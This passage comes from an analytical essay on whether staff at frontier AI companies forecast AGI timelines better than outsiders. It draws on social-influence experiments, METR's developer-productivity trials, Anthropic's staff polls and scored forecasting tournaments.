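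Saving is even harder to interpret, because people with the same timeline could make different choices. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within about three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. Someone who expected AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, might stop saving for retirement. An engineer who fears falling into a "permanent underclass" would save as much as she could, and might refuse to sell any shares.

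### The people these histories leave out

These people are famous, and people with strong opinions are more likely to become famous. The founders are the most extreme cases, because someone who expected AGI in 2100 would be very unlikely to start a company in 2010 to build it. Legg was therefore almost certain to have had a short timeline before DeepMind, and his case is weak evidence about an engineer who joined Google DeepMind in 2025. By then the frontier companies employed thousands of people and offered high pay, interesting problems and prestige. Many recent recruits may have had no timeline when they applied, which would make it easier for inside access or colleagues to shape their views.

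Published career histories also over-represent people who write. Kokotajlo and Lifland keep dated records because forecasting is their job, while most engineers have never written down a forecast date and will remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. The closest we have to testimony from ordinary staff is a report by Buck and Anders that some company employees they know changed their views moderately after seeing private information, while others said it made no great difference. Those conversations were about the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, so we can't tell from them whether the same employees would say that private information had changed when they expect transformative AI.

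## Experiments on social influence and on judging AI from first-hand use

Career histories depend on what people remember about changing their minds. In an experiment, researchers can control what each person sees and compare the answers with a known truth. They can't do this for AI timelines because nobody knows the true date yet. But economists and psychologists have tested how people respond to one another's guesses, and METR has tested how well software developers judge AI's effect on their work.

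### Urns, oxen and Swiss statistics

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory of cascades with two urns. In the simplest version, one urn holds two light balls and one dark ball, and the other holds two dark and one light. The experimenter secretly picks an urn. Participants take turns looking at one ball drawn from it and guessing aloud which urn it is, and they earn money for a correct guess. They hear the earlier guesses but never see the earlier balls.

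In theory, once the first two guesses agree, everyone else should follow them, whatever ball they see. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where one could rationally begin. When the first two balls match, they point to the wrong urn one time in five, so many of these cascades start off wrong.

The participants in such experiments are usually students, who may be easier to influence than experts. Alevy, Haigh and List therefore ran a similar experiment with financial market professionals (*Information Cascades*, 2007). Cascades formed among the professionals too, although they were better than students at judging how reliable the public guesses were.

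Forecasting a date is more like estimating a number than choosing between two options, so experiments on numerical estimates are closer to the case of AI companies. These experiments start from the idea that independent guesses often combine well. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the classic example, in which Francis Galton collected 784 guesses of an ox's weight at a farmers' fair and found that the median was better than the individual guesses. Errors in opposite directions cancel, provided people haven't all made the same mistake.

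In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, and let them revise each answer over five rounds. Between rounds, some students saw no one else's answers, some saw their group's average, and some saw every answer in their group. Students who saw this information gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but their groups' collective estimates became no more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that when a group starts with a bias, this process can cluster its estimates more tightly around the wrong value, and its members can mistake the clustering for agreement on the truth.

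Suppose five engineers expect AGI in 2027, 2029, 2031, 2033 and 2040, and it arrives in 2045. Their average forecast, 2032, is thirteen years too early. If they compare dates and each moves halfway towards the average, the average stays the same, but the range of their forecasts shrinks from thirteen years to six and a half. Anyone who takes the narrower range as a sign of precision will trust the forecasts more, although the engineers have learned nothing new about AI.

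Discussion can also make people more accurate. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which participants in groups of six judged proportions and revised their answers after interacting with each other. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third, so nearly all the gain came from the first exchange. This doesn't contradict Lorenz's result, because a typical individual can improve while the group's average stays where it was. In the example of the five engineers, the one who said 2027 moves closer to the truth, and the typical error falls slightly.

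In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how concentrated influence is in a few people and how the initial estimates are distributed. Influence is probably very concentrated at a frontier company with a famous chief executive who forecasts AGI in public. Whether this makes the staff's forecasts worse depends on what they would have forecast without his influence. If most of their initial forecasts were far too late, a leader with an early date would help. We know of no record of those initial forecasts, so the experiments give no reason to assume that conversation in San Francisco makes forecasts worse.

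Seeing how confident colleagues are may distort forecasts more than talking with them does. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites research on both sides, including work on groups that outperformed their best members and a study in which seeing others' confidence led people to change their predictions for the worse. It also cites evidence that a crowd becomes more accurate when researchers select the people who resist social influence. A company could identify these people by asking staff when they expect AGI, before and after showing them their colleagues' answers. Some of those who don't change their answers will have good private evidence and others will only be stubborn, and nobody can yet check which.

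### Sixteen developers and a stopwatch

The access explanation relies on a different skill, judging AI from first-hand use. Staff at frontier companies use strong models all day, so it seems natural that they would know better than anyone what the models can do. METR tested a version of this assumption in 2025 with open-source software developers.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do anyway, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

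Before each coin flip, the developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. After the study, they thought it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

People who only read about the experiment did even worse. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and paid more for better predictions. The economists expected AI to reduce the time tasks took by 39% and the machine learning experts expected 38%, so expertise in AI gave no advantage, at least in this case. Some of the machine learning experts worked at frontier labs, but the averages don't separate them from academics.

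The developers' impressions were still somewhat informative. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. They could tell which tasks suited AI even though they misjudged how much it helped overall. An engineer at a frontier company may therefore be right that this year's model helps her more than last year's did, even if she badly misjudges how much it helps.

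Becker and colleagues watched 143 hours of the recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort. People can easily mistake easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were choosing to work more slowly because it was easier.

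The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. These developers knew their code extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines, which made it hard for AI to add much. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, got the opposite result at Google, which owns one of the frontier labs. They gave 96 engineers a complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. METR's trial still showed that sixteen skilled people, after many hours with a tool, were wrong about whether it saved them time.

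### More code and more useful work

Counting what developers produce avoids relying on their impressions, but it can also mislead. Becker and colleagues list earlier field studies in which AI raised the number of lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes by 14% to 51%. They warn that AI can raise all of these without raising productivity, because it may write longer code that does the same thing or lead developers to split one change into several. In their own trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time when they could use AI, yet they finished later.

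This is another reason not to read much into the share of a company's code that AI writes. A company would learn more by checking how many finished products or successful experiments the extra code led to. Frontier companies are well placed to do this because they know which experiments they wanted to run and how long each one took.

Developers also choose different tasks when they have AI. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken her ten hours by hand. If she would never have built it without AI, the tenfold speedup has added very little to her project. Speedups on individual tasks therefore overstate the gain in valuable work. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, Anthropic found in 2025 that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have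 done.

METR (2026) found the same problem among its own staff. Using records of seven employees' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it estimated that AI made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for in January 2026. The researcher who made the estimate believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

### What happened with newer models

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were taking up coding agents. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). The interval in the first trial ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the returning developers probably gained from better tools, but both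 new intervals include zero effect.

These results give the 1.04x to 1.2x range mentioned earlier, which METR thinks is probably too low, mainly because the developers keenest on AI didn't take part. Some refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which he couldn't use AI. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

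METR also thinks that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The developers missing from the second trial are probably the ones who work most like engineers at a frontier company. The first trial therefore gives good reason to doubt what heavy users say about their gains, but the second can't be used to measure those gains.

Because the experiment had become so difficult, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. This gap would be expected if people spend some of the time they save on less important tasks.

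METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. It examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, the period in which METR had measured a slowdown among sixteen developers. The respondents were mostly different people doing different work, but they too may have remembered AI as more helpful than it was.

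METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about the earlier trial and correct for the illusion it revealed, but it also considers that they may rely on that trial too much. If so, a shared belief inside METR would be pushing its staff towards caution, much as the community explanation says a shared belief in San Francisco pushes people towards early dates.

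### What Anthropic's staff told the company

Anthropic regularly asks its staff how good its models are at AI research and publishes some of the answers in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Its safety policy requires it to prepare a detailed case about the risks of any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By early 2026 its models scored too well on most of its automated tests for those tests to rule out that ability, so for Claude Opus 4.6 Anthropic relied mainly on a poll of 16 technical staff.

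The poll asked whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools, Opus 4.6 would be more likely than not to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as none out of sixteen. In an earlier poll, none of seven researchers thought that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could fully automate a junior researcher's work.

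These answers sound more like frank assessments than marketing. The staff said that Opus 4.6 could sometimes finish a week's work in less than a day with some help, but also that it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to change its plans when it learned something new. Amodei had written a month earlier that powerful AI could be two years away. The poll asked about the next three months, so his employees' caution doesn't contradict him. But it shows that people with inside access don't just repeat their chief executive's optimism when asked about a specific model and job.

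However, the company also had a reason to prefer a no, because a yes would have meant more safety work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises how Anthropic ran the poll. Staff knew that their answers would help to decide whether stricter safeguards applied, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so estimates of 45% and 1% were recorded the same way. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and one of those five never directly answered the question. METR saw a summary of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. It also agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate such research, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

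Five of the sixteen people polled disagreed with the majority at first, but the result became unanimous after a few private messages. The five may have misunderstood the question, but the published count of zero dissenters makes the staff look more united than their first answers did. The same people's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They worked at the same company with the same model, so access alone didn't lead them to the same conclusion.

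The results also depend on who is surveyed. Anthropic included staff who weren't especially heavy users, and got lower estimates than in its earlier polls of enthusiasts. The February average was a productivity multiple of about 2.5, while the internal survey the AI Futures Project used for its forecasts averaged 4 in April. Better models may account for some of the increase, but the two surveys may also have sampled different mixes of staff.

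The table puts the reported and measured gains on the same approximate scale, where 1 means AI made no difference and 2 means people worked twice as fast or got twice as much done.

| Group | Gain they reported | Gain that METR measured |
|---|---|---|
| 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | Some very large, no average given | 1.2 |
| 47 other open-source developers, from August 2025 | Some very large, no average given | 1.04 |
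| 132 Anthropic staff, August 2025 | 1.5 | None |
| 16 Anthropic staff, February 2026 | 2 | None |
| 349 technical workers, February to April 2026 | 3 for speed, 1.4–2 for value | None |

Only the first row has both an average reported gain and a measured one. METR knows of no other study that has compared the two for the same people on the same measure.

### From today's tasks to a date years away

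Frontier company staff could judge AI's effect on their work better than METR's sixteen developers did, because they have far more practice with AI and can compare their impressions with internal data. But like those developers, they work on large codebases they know well, and they have more reason than an open-source volunteer to want the tools to work. The error METR found was in the developers' sense of their own time, and working at an AI company doesn't obviously protect people from it. METR itself cites the trial as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

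METR's developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). If Anthropic's staff did the same in April, their 4x was really about 2.7x. The extra speed in the AI Futures Project's calculation would then be 1.7 instead of 3, and would need about 0.8 more doublings to reach the group's threshold. If each doubling takes five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, this would delay the forecast date by only about four months.

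An illusion as large as the one METR measured would therefore explain almost none of the two-decade gap between the forecasts of company leaders and academic panels. The assumption about how fast the gain will grow matters far more, and daily use doesn't seem to make people expect very fast growth. METR's 349 respondents said that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable a year later. If the extra value doubled every five months, AI would make their work more than six times as valuable by then. Value should grow more slowly than coding speed, and people tend to underestimate compound growth. Still, these respondents expected gradual improvement even though half of them regularly used Claude Code.

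If frontier company staff expect much faster growth than this, they must have a reason other than everyday use of models that anyone can buy. METR has suggested running the same survey inside the major AI companies, which would show whether their staff expect something different.

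## Scored forecasts: whether access made predictions better

If company staff know things that outsiders don't, they should predict AI progress better, at least over the next few months. Enough forecasts from 2022 to 2025 have now come due to start checking this. But one correct forecast from someone at a frontier company is weak evidence that access helped, because in a year of fast progress an equally bullish outsider might have been right too.

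Forecasting researchers often grade yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose two outsiders and a company employee predict whether AI models will pass two difficult tests by the end of the year, and models pass only the first. The employee is generally as bullish as the second outsider, but has seen good internal results on the first test and poor ones on the second.

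| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Score on first test | Score on second test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical outsider | 30%, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Bullish outsider | 80%, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Bullish employee | 90%, 40% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.085 |

On the first test alone, the employee and the bullish outsider score about the same, and both score far better than the sceptic. The employee's access helps on the second test, where she knew to expect a failure. A fair check would therefore compare company staff with outsiders whose timelines are equally short, using many settled questions, including some where AI did worse than expected. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

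### Outsiders who expected human-level AI by 2030

A survey that the AI Futures Project helped to run at the end of 2024 provides outsiders' forecasts to compare with those of insiders. The organisers recruited volunteers through social media, a mailing list and their own networks (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the 421 responses. Among respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected AI to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

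The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question | Level the organisers gave | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
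| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

If hype had produced these people's short timelines, we would expect them to have overestimated the models. They overestimated scores on one of the five benchmarks, were almost exactly right on two and underestimated scores on the other two. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. They overestimated public concern about AI more than anything else.

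Some of the errors came from overlooked public information. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Anyone who had read the institute's results could have made that correction without working at a company.

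Access would have helped more with a question about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Binksmith and colleagues at first thought the question couldn't be settled, because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, but Epoch AI counts the answer as yes. The employees who ran the biology tests would probably have given much more than 30% in January, because their company designed the tests and decided the rating.

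Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group made more aggressive benchmark forecasts but scored slightly lower on average across the five benchmarks (−0.014 against 0.059, where higher is better). Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time even if the groups were equally good. So respondents with short timelines were not measurably more accurate in 2025. If company staff had clearly beaten these respondents, expecting fast progress would not have explained it. But the organisers asked about timelines, risk and years of experience, not employers, so any staff who took part can't be identified.

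### What early news of o3 was worth

The survey also happened to show the value of early knowledge, because OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. An OpenAI researcher who knew o3's score in early December could therefore have made a much better forecast than an outsider, but only until the announcement.

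The researcher could also have become too optimistic. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the results had expected the FrontierMath score to exceed 50% by the end of the year, and now blames that forecast partly on reading too much into o3. OpenAI had also reported a higher score for o3 than Epoch AI found in its own tests, where the model scored no more than 18.7%.

Individual rankings suggest a smaller benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, came 41st of 413, according to the AI Futures Project, but eighth of the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. So 33 of the 40 people who beat him answered after it, compared with about 27 if the timing had made no difference. Ajeya Cotra (third), Jonas Vollmer (tenth) and Peter Wildeford (14th) also beat him, and none of them worked at a frontier company.

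### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened in AI. Domain experts are experts answering questions in their own field.

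| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts did better than superforecasters at predicting AI progress but worse on climate technology, so knowing a field doesn't seem to reliably improve forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the domain experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median domain expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from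 the air that year, while domain experts had predicted 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than generalists did. That made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about climate technology, which didn't. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. If people tend to enter fields they are optimistic about, this pattern would appear even if the specialists had no better information, so the AI specialists' success is only weak evidence that they knew more.

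Few of these specialists answered questions about AGI. Rose Hadshar lists five domain experts on one such question and nine on another, and the tournament did not require them to work at frontier companies. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Company staff would need to beat the same algorithm before we could credit them with useful private information.

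LEAP's experts have since underestimated AI too. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

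The forecast for 2026 was certainly too low, but the size of the error is harder to judge, because the difference between 14% and 33% on a set of 15 problems is about three problems. According to a note at the end of the post, GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. OpenAI staff could have tried GPT-5.2 before its release on 11 December, while the survey was still open, but the institute's post gives no separate forecast for company staff.

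The panel was probably too cautious again in spring 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, so about 84% of the rise that experts expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks. Anthropic staff were using Mythos before the survey opened, so some of them had good reason to expect a jump.

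### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders have the best access, and their forecasts are the easiest to find. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, "and only a little". A forecaster who expected leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

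Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is also a useful comparison. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. The numbers he then gave for the end of 2026 turned out to be too low. The company leaders also had short timelines, but their forecasts were too early rather than too late. Todd does have a personal interest in showing that his critics were wrong.

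AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By 4 September it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including one each by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI. The site tracks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme, so one success in five is a poor guide to leaders' usual accuracy. The two assessments can also agree on the facts, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the Ledger but only slightly optimistic by Todd's standard.

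Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year. The Ledger counts this as a miss, but the forecast can't be graded because "may" doesn't specify a probability.

Amodei was more definite about code. At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Those deadlines fell in September 2025 and March 2026. The Ledger marks the 90% forecast as missed, which is right if he meant code everywhere, but he may have come close if he meant code at leading AI companies. Pariser reported that a senior official gave the same figure for one frontier lab in autumn 2025. But by June 2026 Amodei himself claimed only that AI was writing "most" of the code at major AI companies, which is less than he had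 forecast for March.

This forecast should have been easy for an insider because it looked only months ahead and Anthropic makes one of the leading coding models. But Amodei's private knowledge was about what Claude could do, and the forecast also depended on how fast programmers elsewhere would adopt such tools.

Anthropic made a larger forecast the same month, in recommendations to the US government: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any software a person can, control physical equipment through digital connections, and work on their own for hours, days or weeks. The forecast period has begun and runs until about March 2027, so the forecast has not yet failed.

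Even Anthropic doesn't claim to know how close it is. After METR's November report, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones. The strongest evidence against Anthropic's forecast comes from other companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. It finds that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so he can't test its forecast directly. But if Anthropic's models behave like OpenAI's, it looks doubtful that they will work reliably for weeks by March.

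If Naam is right, inside evidence should lengthen timelines in this case, because outsiders who extended METR's public chart expected too much, and the companies' own records would have shown them that.

### How quickly a head start wears off

Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they reach. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Skill alone therefore gave them a 240-day advantage, roughly three times Buck's estimate of an employee's head start, though the two figures measure different things. Despite their skill, superforecasters still underestimated AI.

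A simple model shows how a fixed head start helps less the further ahead a forecast looks. Suppose each month brings a surprise of the same typical size, unrelated to earlier ones. The variance of a forecast's error then grows in proportion to the number of months ahead, *T*. Someone who already knows what will happen in the first *L* months has a typical error √(1 − L/T) times as large as everyone else's. The table uses Buck's 2.5 months for *L*.

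| How far ahead the forecast looks | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 24% |
| 1 year | 11% |
| 5 years | 2% |
| 24 years | 0.4% |

Knowing about o3 early improved a one-year forecast by far more than 11%, because o3 was an unusually large surprise. The 11% estimate also leaves out private evidence about the pace of progress, such as a scaling curve.

Better information about current revenue would have fixed only a small part of the error in the 2025 survey's revenue forecasts, because many respondents underestimated growth. The organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue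 actually grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

Accuracy on short-range forecasts may also be a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks. However, those views were about catastrophe, not when AGI will arrive.

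### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five domain experts who answered gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91).

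Differences in wording will make long-range forecasts harder to score. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. This time the institute defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as much. More people answered the second question, but the lower probability for a date twenty years later shows how much the definition can matter.

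Forecasters may also be overconfident about these dates. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and overlapped so little that at most half of them can contain the answer. Respondents to the one-year survey did better on benchmarks, where their 80% ranges contained the true score between 70% and 87% of the time. Their 80% ranges for revenue contained the true figure 58% of the time.

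The company leaders' dates for AGI can be tested first. If nobody has built it by the end of 2029, Amodei and Hassabis will have been wrong. The LEAP panel's forecast will be much harder to prove wrong because it is spread over several decades. AGI in 2028 would be strong evidence against it but would not strictly refute it, since the panel's members never ruled out an early date.
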